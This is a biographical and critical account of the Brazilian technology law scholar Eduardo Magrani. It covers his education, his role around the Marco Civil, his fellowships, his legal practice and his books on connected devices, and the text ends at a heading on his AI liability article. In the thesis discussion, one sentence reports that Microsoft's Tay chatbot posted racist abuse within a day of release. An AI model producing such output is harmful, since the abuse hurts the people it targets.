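# Eduardo Magrani: education, career and main publications of a Brazilian technology law scholar

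## Legal education and research in Rio de Janeiro

Eduardo José Guedes Magrani is a Brazilian lawyer and legal scholar who works on internet regulation, data protection and artificial intelligence. His main publications are *Democracia Conectada* ("Connected Democracy", 2014), a book about online political participation; a doctoral thesis and related books about connected devices; and a 2019 article on who should be responsible for harm that AI systems cause. According to some profiles, he also helped write the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's Law 12.965 of 23 April 2014, which sets out rights and duties for internet use.

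Magrani trained and did his early research at a few institutions in Rio. He took his degrees at PUC-Rio, the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. FGV Direito Rio is the Rio law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private teaching and research institution. The law school houses the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), which researches internet law and advised the government on the Marco Civil. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) researches technology policy.

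### Degrees

Magrani finished his law degree at PUC-Rio in 2010, his master's in 2014 and his doctorate in 2018. The postgraduate dates are the most reliable because they come from the university's own approval pages. He defended his master's dissertation, *A Esfera Pública Conectada*, on 18 March 2014. Marcia Nina Bernardes supervised it, and the examiners were Caitlin Sampaio Mulholland of PUC-Rio and Sérgio Branco of FGV Direito Rio. Mulholland supervised his doctoral thesis, *A Internet das Coisas*, on privacy and ethics in a world of connected objects. Magrani defended it on 17 April 2018. Branco was again an examiner, as was Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza, a former deputy coordinator of CTS-FGV.

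The biographical note in the dissertation gives the 2010 date, and the one in the thesis also lists exchange periods at the University of Coimbra in Portugal and the Université Stendhal in Grenoble, France. Magrani presumably supplied both notes himself.

Magrani's doctoral thesis names only PUC-Rio, but CCA, a Portuguese law firm he joined in 2022, describes the degree differently. The firm's page introduces him as holding a PhD from the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University, then attributes the degree to Universidade Nova in Lisbon and PUC-Rio together. The Harvard claim is a mistake, because the thesis is from PUC-Rio and CCA's own list of his posts has him as an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center from 2020, two years after he defended it. The mention of Nova may refer to a later recognition of the degree in Portugal, but that is a guess.

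### From dissertation to *Democracia Conectada*

The publisher Juruá and FGV Direito Rio published Magrani's master's dissertation as a book, *Democracia Conectada*, within months, in 2014. The book has the same three chapters and an updated account of the Marco Civil, which had since become law.

Magrani starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of the public sphere, the spaces between private life on one side and the state and the economy on the other, where people argue about common problems. Discussion filters and condenses concerns from private life into public opinion, which, if strong enough, passes through what Magrani calls the bureaucratic floodgates of the political system and influences decisions. Law made this way has a better claim to acceptance because the people it binds have had a chance to argue over it. Magrani's offline example is participatory budgeting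 in Porto Alegre, where residents deliberate over municipal spending.

Magrani follows the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and the sociologist Manuel Castells in extending Habermas's theory to the internet, which Habermas did not have in mind. Publishing online costs little and many people can address many others at once, so more concerns should reach the floodgates. Magrani expects the internet to improve scrutiny of officials, direct involvement in decisions, and the quality of public opinion.

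The middle chapter lists many reasons why this may not happen. Only 49% of Brazilians, about 81 million people, used the internet in 2012. Users face too much information, and platforms filter what they see based on their past behaviour. Like-minded people cluster together, and technical vocabulary drives non-specialists out of policy debates. Politicians rarely answer. States can also use the same network for surveillance or switch it off, as the Egyptian government did in January 2011.

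Magrani then applies the theory to two Brazilian cases, the Marco Civil consultation, which the government started, and the street protests of June 2013, which began over bus fares and spread to more than 130 cities. He credits social networks with the speed and scale of the protests, but thinks that anger over corruption, police violence and unresponsive parties would very probably have produced revolts anyway, perhaps smaller and slower ones. He offers no way to test this claim, and he concedes that his cases lack the rigour of proper case studies. The book is best read as a theoretical argument with two illustrations. Its modest practical advice is that governments should open more online channels and bring more people online to use them.

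In the preface, Pedro Abramovay goes further, arguing that scepticism about online politics comes from Europe and North America, where institutions have become rigid, and that a young democracy such as Brazil has more room to experiment. Abramovay had a stake in the matter because he had headed the secretariat that ran the Marco Civil consultation.

### Projects at CTS-FGV

Magrani was a researcher and project leader at CTS-FGV from 2010 to 2017, according to CCA and *Eduardo Magrani*, a profile from CEDIS, a research centre at Universidade Nova's law school. FGV itself confirmed the affiliation when it published his comments on a government plan for connected devices, introducing him as a law professor and CTS researcher.

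Much of the work concerned copyright. He managed the Access to Knowledge Brazil project, which the Open Society Foundations financed. Through it he took part in debates on copyright reform and internet regulation, according to *Eduardo Magrani, Prof. Dr*, his profile at HIIG, the Berlin institute where he was a fellow in 2017. CCA also lists *Direitos Autorais em Reforma* ("Reforming Copyright"), a 2011 FGV book, among his publications.

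From 2012 to 2017, Magrani coordinated Creative Commons Brazil, the national branch of the organisation that writes standard copyright licences. Authors use these licences to let others copy and reuse their work on stated terms without asking permission. Magrani used one for *Democracia Conectada*, which anyone may copy and adapt for non-commercial purposes if they credit him and pass on the same terms.

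Magrani's other long project was a Latin American newsletter on internet law and human rights, for which he coordinated the Brazilian side. A group of organisations from the region planned it in 2012, and the first issue came out in June 2013. CTS-FGV ran it with Derechos Digitales in Chile, the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles in Argentina and Fundación Karisma in Colombia, and each month's articles appeared in Portuguese, Spanish and English. In May 2017 he collected nearly 80 of the articles in *Digital Rights: Latin America and the Caribbean*, whose seven parts cover subjects including privacy, free expression, copyright, activism and surveillance.

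The authors were mostly activists, officials and academics writing about disputes in their own countries. One article covers fingerprint checks on people buying flour in Venezuela, and another covers how Cubans get streaming content without an internet connection. Magrani wrote or co-wrote six pieces, including articles on copyright reform, the collective management of music rights, open educational resources and the June protests. The volume is more a record of debates as they happened than a work of scholarship, and it is valuable for its range.

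### The drafting of the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil began as a reaction to Bill 84/1999, known as the Azeredo Law after the senator who promoted it. The bill would have criminalized a range of online conduct, and its definitions were so broad that, on one reading, copying a song from an MP3 player to a computer was an offence. Ronaldo Lemos, the coordinator of CTS-FGV, argued in 2007 that Brazil should settle civil rights and responsibilities online before writing criminal rules. Activists campaigned against the bill under the name "Mega Não" ("Mega No"). According to *A legislação e a internet* (2015), a group of them asked President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva for a civil framework at a free software forum in Porto Alegre in 2009, and he agreed.

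The job went to the Ministry of Justice's Secretariat for Legislative Affairs, which partnered with CTS-FGV. The fullest independent account of what followed is Brito Cruz's University of São Paulo master's dissertation, *Direito, Democracia e Cultura Digital* (2015), which draws on interviews with the organisers. The ministry's IT staff expected to need two and a half years to launch a consultation site. Guilherme Almeida de Almeida, the secretariat's chief of staff, bypassed them and opened a blog on CulturaDigital.br, a Ministry of Culture platform.

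The public discussed principles there from 29 October to 17 December 2009, under three headings: individual and collective rights, the liability of intermediaries, and guidelines for government. The main inspiration was a set of principles that Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) had adopted in 2009, according to the committee's own *CGI e o Marco Civil*. This round drew more than 800 comments. The ministry then spent about four months sorting them and writing a draft bill. From 8 April to 30 May 2010 it invited comments on each article of the draft and received 1,168 contributions.

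CTS-FGV researchers and the secretariat met often to sort the comments and weigh the arguments, and Brito Cruz found that these meetings shaped most of the text. The ministry made the most contentious decisions itself. Almeida told Brito Cruz that the CTS researchers were "literally consultants" and that the ministry always had the final say.

Magrani praises the process for producing the first Brazilian bill to come out of an online consultation. He objects, however, that half the population had no internet access, that the debate was too technical for many who did, and that the team was not transparent enough about how it turned comments into text. He also notes that some majority opinions were left out of the draft. He nevertheless writes that a significant part of the community built the text, which overstates participation, since Brito Cruz counted 331 distinct participants across both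 rounds.

Congress received the bill in August 2011 and spent more than two and a half years on it. Telephone companies, the copyright industry and the Federal Police pressed for changes, including weaker guarantees of net neutrality (the rule that network operators treat all traffic alike) and longer storage of users' access records. In his March 2014 dissertation, Magrani warned that Congress might pass a text that conflicted with the consultation. After the law passed in April, he revised the chapter for the book and judged the law positive on balance, because legislators had not accepted all the changes he considered most harmful.

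Magrani's role in this is harder to determine. CEDIS lists him as "Co-Developer of Brazil's first comprehensive Internet legislation". HIIG describes him more cautiously, as engaging strongly in the discussions that led to the law, and the editor's biography in *Digital Rights* uses almost the same wording.

Brito Cruz, who also wrote for the newsletter that Magrani coordinated, provides independent support for some involvement. His table of people who took part in preparing and running the consultation includes Eduardo Magrani and has a separate entry for Bruno Magrani, another CTS researcher, so the two were not confused. But the table gives seven CTS researchers the same job description and does not list their individual tasks.

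Magrani joined CTS-FGV in 2010, after the discussion of principles had closed in December 2009. No profile gives the month he joined. If he arrived early in the year, he could have worked on the first draft of the bill and the article-by-article consultation. If he arrived after May, the remaining work was sorting the final comments, revising the text before it went to Congress, and taking part in the public debate during the years it spent there. He may have contributed to the discussion of principles before he joined, since HIIG dates his work on public policy from 2008, but there is no evidence that he was involved in the project at that stage.

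His own writing from the time does not settle the question either. In his dissertation he describes the Marco Civil as the joint work of CTS-FGV and the ministry, and does not claim any part in the drafting. In the acknowledgements he thanks his CTS colleagues for the chance to help with projects of social and legal importance, but does not name the projects. The evidence supports calling him a member of the research team that advised the ministry. "Co-developer" is defensible if it means only that, but readers would probably take it to mean he was one of the law's principal authors.

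### ITS Rio and teaching

Magrani left CTS-FGV in 2017 and was a coordinator at ITS Rio until 2019. CopyrightX's *Eduardo Magrani* (2018), a profile from a Harvard Law School copyright course, gives his field there as law and technology. The profile's heading lists him as "Director" of the institute, but its body text and the biographical note in his thesis both use "coordinator", which is the safer title. The profiles do not link any particular project to the post. The institute promoted his research in July 2018, when its *A Internet das Coisas* (2018) presented his new book on connected devices to readers.

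He taught throughout these years. CCA dates his teaching at FGV from 2015, but the dissertation of March 2014 already lists him as a professor there. According to CCA, he began teaching at PUC-Rio in 2017 and at IBMEC, a private Brazilian education group, in 2018. He taught law and technology and intellectual property at all three institutions, according to *Eduardo Magrani*, his author page at the journal Internet Policy Review. CopyrightX states that he also taught on MBA and LL.M. courses at FGV and PUC-Rio, and CCA states that he taught data protection and the governance of algorithms at FGV's São Paulo branch.

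## Fellowships in Germany, legal practice and data-protection roles

Magrani held research posts in Germany at HIIG in Berlin (2017), the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2019–2020) and the Technical University of Munich (from 2020) while continuing his career in Brazil. He became a partner at the Brazilian law firm Demarest in 2020 and joined CCA in Lisbon in 2022. He also helped lead the National Institute for Data Protection (INPD), which, despite its name, is a Brazilian association and not a government body.

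### Research posts in Germany

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), which studies how digital technology changes society, lists Magrani as a 2017 fellow in its research group "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet". Global constitutionalism is the study of whether constitutional principles, such as fundamental rights, can limit power that crosses borders. Magrani was then a doctoral candidate at PUC-Rio, writing his thesis on how to regulate the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). He defended it the following April, so his time at HIIG presumably contributed to it, but HIIG does not link any publication to the fellowship. CopyrightX calls him a "Senior Fellow" of the institute, though HIIG's own title, "Fellow", is more reliable.

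From 2019 to 2020 Magrani was a senior fellow at the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union. He covered global innovation policy, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in its programme for European and international cooperation. The author's note to his *Hackeo al electorado* (2020), in the foundation's Latin American magazine *Diálogo Político*, lists this post, as do his later CVs. KAS also published an edition of his book *Entre Dados e Robôs* ("Among Data and Robots").

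The dates of the Munich post are less certain. Several profiles list a "post-doctorate" on data protection and the ethics of AI from the university's Munich Center for Technology in Society. CCA dates the post from 2020 in one list and the qualification to 2021 in another. *Mr Eduardo Magrani*, his profile as a Demarest partner in the legal directory Legal 500, gives 2020. He probably started in 2020 and finished in 2021. A post-doctorate is a period of research after the doctorate, not a further degree, although CCA and Legal 500 both list it beside his degrees.

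None of the profiles lists a supervisor, project or publication from Munich. The only concrete result is some teaching. According to CCA, he was a guest lecturer at the university and headed a module called "Governance of Digitalisation, Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence".

### "Hacking the Electorate"

Magrani's paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is a policy brief, not original research. The foundation published it in English in a series of short papers with recommendations, as its *Hacking the Electorate* explains, and in Spanish in *Diálogo Político*. It also became a chapter of a Brazilian book.

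Campaigns have always collected information about voters to decide where to hold rallies, which districts to focus on, and what to send to supporters, undecided voters and opponents. In Magrani's view, they can now get more data and act on it more precisely. Parties gather email addresses and phone numbers at rallies and through merchandise. People reveal far more on social networks, where they also increasingly get their political news. Online advertising can then reach chosen groups, often at a much lower cost than older methods.

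His main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British data firm known for its part in the 2016 US presidential campaign. The company admitted to holding more than 5,000 data points on 220 million Americans, combining psychological data from Facebook with consumer records from data companies. Firms like this use personal data to estimate things people never disclosed, and campaigns use the resulting profiles to help decide who sees which advertisement and where to spend their effort. For example, a voter whose purchases and online activity suggest a fear of crime might get an advertisement about burglaries that the neighbours don't see.

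Magrani argues that unauthorised use of personal data also makes misinformation more precise. Someone with access to personal profiles can send a false story to the people most likely to believe it. Profiles can also help target digital astroturfing, in which organisers use fake or coordinated accounts to make a campaign look like a spontaneous grassroots movement. Voters who do not know how a campaign uses their data cannot exercise their rights over that data. Magrani sees this as a threat to independent choice and therefore to human dignity.

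His evidence for the effect on voters is thin. He cites a European Parliamentary Research Service study for the claim that these methods are interfering with politics in several countries, but gives no estimate of how many votes they change. He also sets an oddly high standard when he writes that citizens can choose genuinely only if they are certain that nobody has intentionally influenced their decision, since every leaflet and speech is meant to influence voters. His narrower complaint, that voters cannot see how campaigns use their data, is more convincing and is enough to support his legal argument.

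In *Hacking the Electorate*, Magrani argues that general data protection law can already apply to campaigns. He relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and on the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, passed in August 2018. Under both, a campaign that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as the voter's consent, and must be transparent, fair and accountable. Political opinions and ethnic origin, which are very useful to a campaign, count as sensitive data and get stricter protection. KAS advertises the paper as giving examples of how campaigns can comply. These are presumably in the annex to the English text, since the Spanish version has no annex and few practical examples.

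Magrani concedes that data protection law and electoral law fit together poorly. When he wrote, there was little case law, and specialists were still debating how the rules applied to campaigning. The LGPD took effect only in September 2020. The GDPR lets member states add exceptions, and Magrani warns that these can leave voters better protected in one country than in another, and that some may restrict free expression or even encourage disinformation. He draws here on a 2019 report about the internet and Brazilian elections coordinated by Brito Cruz.

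He proposes that electoral laws and electoral authorities' rules refer expressly to data protection law. Courts, data protection authorities and companies would then have to work together to enforce it. This would do more to curb targeting than falsehood. Data protection law would not stop a party from broadcasting the same lie to the whole country, since doing so requires no personal data.

### Harvard, Lisbon and the disputed doctorate

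The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, named Magrani one of 27 incoming affiliates for the 2020–2021 academic year. It listed affiliates separately from fellows and faculty associates. The centre ran the first term remotely because of the pandemic. It now lists him on its alumni pages as a "Former Affiliate" under AI ethics and governance, privacy and security, and media and democracy. He was already connected to Harvard through CopyrightX, which listed him among its teachers by February 2018.

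None of this involved a degree, although CCA mentions a Harvard doctorate. Elsewhere, CCA credits his doctorate to both Universidade Nova and PUC-Rio, but this also has little support. CEDIS, which is part of Nova's law school, lists Magrani as a member of its data protection observatory but mentions no Nova degree, though it would have good reason to. Legal 500 credits only PUC-Rio. The observatory is his only confirmed connection to Nova. CEDIS also mistakenly adds "Juris Doctor" to his doctorate, since that is an American professional law degree and his law degree is Brazilian.

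Magrani taught at the Catholic University of Portugal in Lisbon. CCA calls him a professor there, while the biography on the university's website gives his title as "Visiting Professor". According to CEDIS, he taught modules on big data and law, law in a digital economy, and the Internet of Things.

### Law firms and Google

Magrani has been a lawyer since 2010, according to HIIG, and first worked on digital rights, corporate law and intellectual property. CCA lists him as a founding partner of Magrani & Pragmácio Advogados from 2013 to 2020, so he had his own firm during most of his time at CTS-FGV and all of his time at ITS Rio. CopyrightX lists him on the Rio bar association's committees for information technology, legal education and start-ups, and according to Legal 500 he was also a founding member of the association's data protection committee.

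In 2020 he became a partner in Demarest's Rio office. Legal 500 lists him there in two practice areas: data privacy and cybersecurity, and intellectual property and innovation. CCA and CEDIS both describe him as head of both areas, but the Legal 500 profile, which dates from his time at the firm, gives his title only as "Partner", which is the safer description. According to CCA, he also edited a book on the LGPD in 2020.

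Magrani joined CCA's technology, media and telecommunications practice in April 2022 as "Senior Of Counsel", a title for an experienced lawyer who works with a firm without being a partner. The firm says he has experience in information security and data governance cases for multinational companies, and in smart-city projects, but names no clients. Legal 500's *Filipe Mayer*, an entry on one of the heads of CCA's data protection team, singles out Magrani for "strong performance in data protection, IP, AI and cybersecurity mandates". This is better evidence than a firm's own praise, although legal directories rely partly on what firms submit.

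CEDIS also lists him as Google's regional legal counsel for Portugal, on secondment from CCA, an arrangement in which a law firm temporarily lends a lawyer to a client. CEDIS gives no dates, but the secondment cannot have begun before he joined CCA in April 2022. CCA does not mention it in its profile of him.

He had probably left CCA by 2025. A later CCA team list, on a page that also announces events from that year, does not include him and lists someone else as the firm's only "Of Counsel". The latest dated evidence of him at CCA is a 2024 ranking on his profile there, in which the directory Chambers and Partners gave Band 2 for technology, media and telecommunications in Portugal. CCA does not specify whether the ranking is his or the firm's. No dated source gives his position in 2025 or 2026.

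### The National Institute for Data Protection

The INPD (Instituto Nacional de Proteção de Dados) is an association that studies privacy and data protection and helps public and private organisations with them. According to his CV, *Rafael Almeida Oliveira Reis*, the lawyer Rafael Reis co-founded the institute and was its executive secretary from 2019. The CV mentions studies by members and specialised committees but does not name any of them. No profile describes Magrani as a founder, though he was in the leadership from early on.

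Magrani was vice president in 2019 and president from 2020 until the end of 2021 or very soon after. Internet Policy Review listed him as vice president in the author profile for his 2019 article, and CCA dates his presidency from 2020. CCA lists the presidency as continuing to the "Present", but it does the same for his partnership at Demarest, so the list must predate his move to Lisbon. Reis became president in 2022, in January according to *Rafael Reis* on The Org, a site that aggregates career data. CEDIS still listed Magrani as president after he joined CCA, which is out of date.

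Brazil's data protection regulator is the ANPD, not the INPD. A provisional measure created the ANPD in 2018, and Congress confirmed it by law in 2019, according to Demarest's *Atuação da ANPD* (2024). In October 2022 it became an autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality. Its initials originally stood for National Data Protection Authority. By March 2026 it was called the National Data Protection Agency, the name used in the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*, which approved its internal structure.

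The names are similar enough to mislead people abroad. Forum 2000, a Prague organisation that runs conferences on democracy, introduced Magrani as "President, National Institute for Data Protection" with the country underneath, which makes the position sound like a public office.

In 2023 the regulator, the ANPD, invited outside organisations to nominate people for 13 of the 23 seats on its advisory council. It received 72 candidacies, according to *Voto nº 18/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD*, the written vote of one of its directors (Leitão, 2023). Reis stood for one of the three seats for civil-society organisations working on data protection, presumably as the INPD's nominee. The council can propose guidelines and suggest actions to the ANPD, but its role is only consultative, so a seat would not have given the INPD any regulatory power.

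### Claimed work on national AI strategies

According to CEDIS, Magrani advised Germany and Brazil as they drew up their national AI strategies. No known document from either government names him in that role. The CCA, Legal 500 and Catholic University profiles omit this work, although it would be among the most impressive entries in any of them. CEDIS also credits him with coordinating projects on responsible AI in the Brazilian public sector, but doesn't name any.

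The claim is consistent with the dates. Germany adopted its AI strategy in November 2018 and updated it in December 2020, by which time Magrani had worked on AI policy at KAS. Brazil published its strategy in April 2021 after a public consultation. He could have commented on either, which could loosely be described as advising on a CV. A formal appointment would normally appear in official records, so any summary of his career should omit the claim until such a record is found.

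## The doctoral thesis and the books on connected devices

Magrani's doctoral thesis, *A Internet das Coisas: Privacidade e Ética na Era da Hiperconectividade* ("The Internet of Things: Privacy and Ethics in the Age of Hyperconnectivity"), is 333 pages long and led to two books in 2018. It examines how Brazilian law should deal with everyday objects that collect data about people and increasingly make decisions for them. He argues that existing law protects people too little, that Brazil needs a general data protection law, and that this law should be based on an ethical theory that takes the influence of machines into account.

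He defended the thesis four months before the LGPD passed. Besides Branco and Souza, the examiners included Gisele Cittadino of PUC-Rio and Danilo Doneda of FGV. Doneda had helped draft the government's data protection bill, which Magrani favours in the thesis.

### Defining the Internet of Things

Specialists disagree about what the Internet of Things includes. Magrani cites both the usual broad definition and a stricter one from the Brazilian technology researcher Silvio Meira, who requires a "thing" to compute, communicate and control something. A device with no sensors or moving parts to control is just a networked machine, one that cannot communicate is a digital control system, and one that cannot compute only does telemetry. An internet-connected thermostat that measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating meets all three requirements.

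Magrani weighs the benefits of connected devices against their risks in the first part of the thesis. Sensors can tell farmers when an animal is ill or pregnant, health monitors can update doctors on patients between visits, and cities can use the data to reduce congestion. He cites forecasts of 25 to 50 billion connected devices by 2020 and an economic impact of more than $11 trillion in 2025. In comments to FGV, he put the 2020 figure at about 100 billion. Forecasts that vary this much are weak evidence, but his legal argument does not depend on them.

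The risks come partly from manufacturers of toys, locks and lamps, who often have little experience of digital security and, because their profit margins are low, little money for it. They also sell the same small computer in huge numbers, so a hacker who finds one flaw can get into devices in many homes. Magrani's most striking example is My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a Bluetooth microphone. It asked children for their parents' names, their school and their home address, and strangers could connect to it and speak to the child. German regulators banned it as an illegal surveillance device.

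### A smart speaker under Brazilian law

Since Brazil had no general data protection law at the time, Magrani assesses connected devices under the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 and the Marco Civil. One of his examples is the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker that has to monitor speech in the room to detect its activation word. He concludes that it records voices permanently, but that doesn't follow, because a device can detect a word without storing the rest of the speech it picks up. His concern that a hacker could take over the microphone is sounder.

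Under the consumer code, the seller must tell buyers about the speaker's risks. Companies may not sell a product they know or should know is highly dangerous to health or safety, and they must alert the authorities if they discover the danger later. Magrani treats the risk to privacy as a danger of this kind, although the code's article mentions only health and safety. If a defect causes harm, the manufacturer is strictly liable, so it must pay even if it took proper care. The owner can also see and correct any consumer records the company keeps.

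The Marco Civil also requires the company to explain what data it collects and why, and to obtain express consent in a clause separate from the rest of the contract. The company needs consent or another legal ground to share the data with anyone else, and must delete it on request when the relationship ends, except for records the law requires it to keep. These rules also bind foreign companies that serve Brazilians, and fines can reach 10% of the group's revenue in Brazil.

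The speaker's owner therefore has many rights on paper, but Magrani finds several gaps:

- The Marco Civil covers only the internet, so it does not reach abuses of privacy in the physical world.
- No specialised public body checks what companies do with personal data.
- The statute does not define "personal data" or "sensitive data". This gap was smaller than he suggests, because a 2016 decree had defined personal data, as Spadaccini de Teffé notes in *Proteção de dados pessoais na Rede* (2018), a review of one of his books.
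- Consent works badly. Few people can follow the terms they accept, and a device that exchanges data constantly cannot ask permission each time. The speaker may also hear guests, who have agreed to nothing.
- The company may store recordings on servers abroad. Magrani thinks Brazilian law is unclear here, though by his own account the Marco Civil already covers many such cases. The harder problem is probably enforcement against a company with no office in Brazil.

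### The data protection bill and the LGPD

The Ministry of Justice had been working on a data protection law since 2010. It held two public consultations, and the second drew about 1,800 comments in 2015. The government sent Bill 5276 to Congress in 2016. Magrani preferred it to a rival Senate bill because its definitions were more precise. He compared its principles with those of the European Union's GDPR and found them practically identical. He left American law aside because the United States has no general data protection statute, only rules for sectors such as health and finance.

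Three of the bill's principles would matter most for the speaker. Under the purpose principle, the company must say in advance what it will use the data for. Under the adequacy principle, the use must match what the owner can legitimately expect. Under the necessity principle, the company may collect only the minimum it needs. Magrani reports the objection that a strict necessity rule would hold back innovation in connected devices, since companies often find new uses for data after collecting it. Following the consumer institute Idec, he answers that large stores of data also attract thieves.

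The LGPD, which grew out of the group of bills that included Bill 5276, closed several of the gaps. It applies offline as well as online and defines both personal and sensitive data. It accepts legal grounds other than consent, so companies need not ask permission for every exchange, but people have less power to refuse. It regulates transfers abroad and covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Brazil, but these rules alone do not solve the problem of enforcement.

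The main gap remaining in August 2018 was the lack of a regulator. In *A Internet das Coisas no Brasil*, a November paper for the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, Magrani (2018) pointed out that the final text had left the question of an authority open. The regulator, the ANPD, was created a month later.

### Anonymity and control over data

Magrani doubts that legislation alone can keep up with technology, so he adds two proposals. The first is a right not to be tracked, which he had already proposed in a 2017 article for Internet Policy Review on what he called the "Internet of Anonymous Things".

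Hiding a name, the usual meaning of anonymity, does not stop a company from singling someone out by combining their location, habits and purchases. Magrani therefore adopts the philosopher Kathleen Wallace's account of anonymity, in which people are anonymous when others cannot link their known traits together. On this view, privacy includes the freedom to use tools such as Tor, software that hides who is browsing.

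Brazil's constitution is an obstacle because it forbids anonymity in the same clause that protects free expression. Magrani argues that the ban covers only the expression of thought, not other activities. Even for speech, he would allow anonymity that harms nobody and helps protect other rights, and he points out that Brazil already accepts anonymous reports of crimes. He would not protect people who use anonymity to break the law.

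The legal argument is stronger than the technical one. Magrani concedes that the idea of an anonymous "thing" needs more conceptual work and that every existing method has drawbacks. A thermostat that learns a household's routine also presents a basic conflict, because it works by linking the traits he wants to keep apart. The LGPD did not create a general right not to be tracked.

His second proposal is to let people hold and manage their own data. He illustrates the present imbalance with the American retailer Target, which used combinations of purchases such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements to estimate that a customer was pregnant. He then describes three projects that would give individuals more control:

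- **Digital Me** is free software that gathers a person's digital records on a server they control and helps them organise and search the records.
- **Hub of All Things**, from researchers at six British universities, is a personal data store with a marketplace where people can exchange data for services, discounts or money.
- **MyData**, a Nordic model, leaves data with many different services but lets people manage all their permissions from one account and withdraw them.

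MyData relies on consent, which Magrani calls ineffective. He thinks its technical design could make consent effective, because software can read, compare and process standardised permissions automatically. That would make consent easier to manage, but it would not help someone who has to accept a company's terms to use an essential service. The Hub's marketplace carries a related risk, since people who need money have more reason to sell their privacy. The LGPD moved slightly towards the MyData model by giving people a right to transfer their data to another provider.

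### From Habermas to Latour

The third part of the thesis revises the theory that *Democracia Conectada* took from Habermas. In Habermas's discourse ethics, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after free and equal discussion. Magrani argues that this theory leaves out software that now takes part in public debate or determines what people see. He mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse on Twitter within 24 hours of its release.

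To describe this influence, he borrows the word "actant" from the French anthropologist Bruno Latour, who uses it for anything, human or not, that affects what happens. Magrani develops the point in an English-language article with the same abstract as the thesis. He follows Latour in treating objects as social actors, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek in holding that no technology is morally neutral, because each one affects how people perceive the world and act in it.

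Latour puts all actors on the same level. Magrani disagrees, because a door has much less influence over a person than an AI system that learns from data. He therefore wants different rules for simple objects and for sociotechnical systems, which are networks of people, institutions and devices whose joint action produces a result. This distinction makes the theory more useful to lawmakers because it gives them a reason to treat a smart speaker differently from a door. But the theory does not settle who should pay when a system causes harm, because having influence is not the same as being responsible. Magrani takes up that question in his 2019 article.

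In the same English-language article, he discusses how to govern algorithms whose results people cannot explain. Following Doneda and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida, he argues that regulators can often act on the data that feed an algorithm, for example by requiring that the data be correct and lawfully obtained. He overstates European law when he writes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of any algorithmic decision. The GDPR's special rules cover fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and scholars dispute how much explanation those rules require.

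### Law as meta-technology

The last part of Magrani's argument concerns "techno-regulation", a term he takes from the Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo. People can usually disobey a law and face the consequences, but a product's design can make disobedience impossible. The Nest thermostat, which Magrani wrongly attributes to Amazon instead of Google, is a small example from earlier in the thesis. One owner complained that it did not respond to manual commands, so she had to wait for the system to change the temperature. Companies that design products this way set rules for their customers without public debate.

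Magrani responds by treating law as a "meta-technology", a technology for governing other technologies. In his view, law should govern how design shapes behaviour, so that fundamental rights limit what companies build. For example, to protect people who never read the terms of service, a law could require a manual override on every connected thermostat or a switch that cuts off the microphone on every smart speaker.

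Regulating product design is difficult because legislators would have to understand the products well, and Magrani himself writes that technology changes faster than legislation. He also warns that rigid rules could block useful inventions. Broad duties, such as building in security from the start, would last longer than detailed specifications but leave more decisions to regulators and courts.

### The two books of 2018

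*A internet das coisas* (FGV Editora) is essentially a book version of the thesis's first part. Its four chapters have almost the same headings as that part: technology and innovation, the three eras of the internet, benefits and risks. Magrani added an annex on a Brazilian strategy for the Internet of Things, which he wrote with Silvio Meira and four others. Doneda wrote the preface. The book's Creative Commons licence allows commercial use, unlike that of *Democracia Conectada*.

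*Entre dados e robôs* (Magrani, 2018), which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation published in Rio, covers more of the thesis in 196 pages. It reuses some text from the FGV book but cuts the introductory material from 74 pages to 17. The ethics chapter keeps all its main headings, including law as meta-technology, and takes up about two-fifths of the book. The right not to be tracked and the personal data projects no longer have their own sections. One heading changes from Brazil's "regulatory proposal" to its "regulation", which suggests that Magrani revised the chapter after the LGPD passed. A second edition followed in 2019.

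*Entre dados e robôs* presents his whole argument, while the FGV book is the better introduction to the technology. The thesis remains the best source for his detailed case on anonymity.

The warmest praise for the books comes from people close to him. Branco and Mulholland, who had examined and supervised the thesis, introduced *Entre dados e robôs*. Spadaccini de Teffé reviewed the FGV book in the law journal Civilistica.com. She recommended it to lawyers and general readers for its clear writing and its treatment of a subject that Brazilian legal scholars had hardly explored. She particularly liked the distinction between useful and useless connected things, which led her to ask how to stop companies from connecting products just to charge more for them. She was a researcher at ITS Rio, where Magrani was a coordinator, and he thanks her in the thesis. Her review summarizes the book reliably,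 but it contains no criticism and is not an independent assessment.

At least one later Brazilian law article takes its description of hyperconnectivity from the 2019 edition of Magrani's *Entre dados e robôs*.

### Brazil's national plan

Magrani also commented on the government's plan for the Internet of Things, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and BNDES, the national development bank, agreed in December 2016 to prepare. A two-month public consultation drew more than 2,000 comments, a large number by Brazilian standards. Magrani nevertheless told FGV that the consultation showed how little people took part in politics online and how few understood what connected devices would do to their lives. His conclusion does not follow from the number of comments alone, since people may understand a technology without answering a government consultation.

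In the Igarapé paper, Magrani explains that the plan prioritized cities, health, farming and industry. The plan also recommended a single data protection regulator with its own budget and the power to make decisions independently. He supported this, especially because connected public services could let the state and private companies watch people more closely.

The paper also covers a less visible tax dispute. The draft decree classed the Internet of Things as infrastructure for other services rather than a telecommunications service, so it could avoid a tax burden of about 45%. Magrani saw the commercial advantage but considered the use of personal and corporate data one of the most important unresolved questions. The government adopted the plan by decree in June 2019.

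## The 2019 article on liability for AI and legal status for robots

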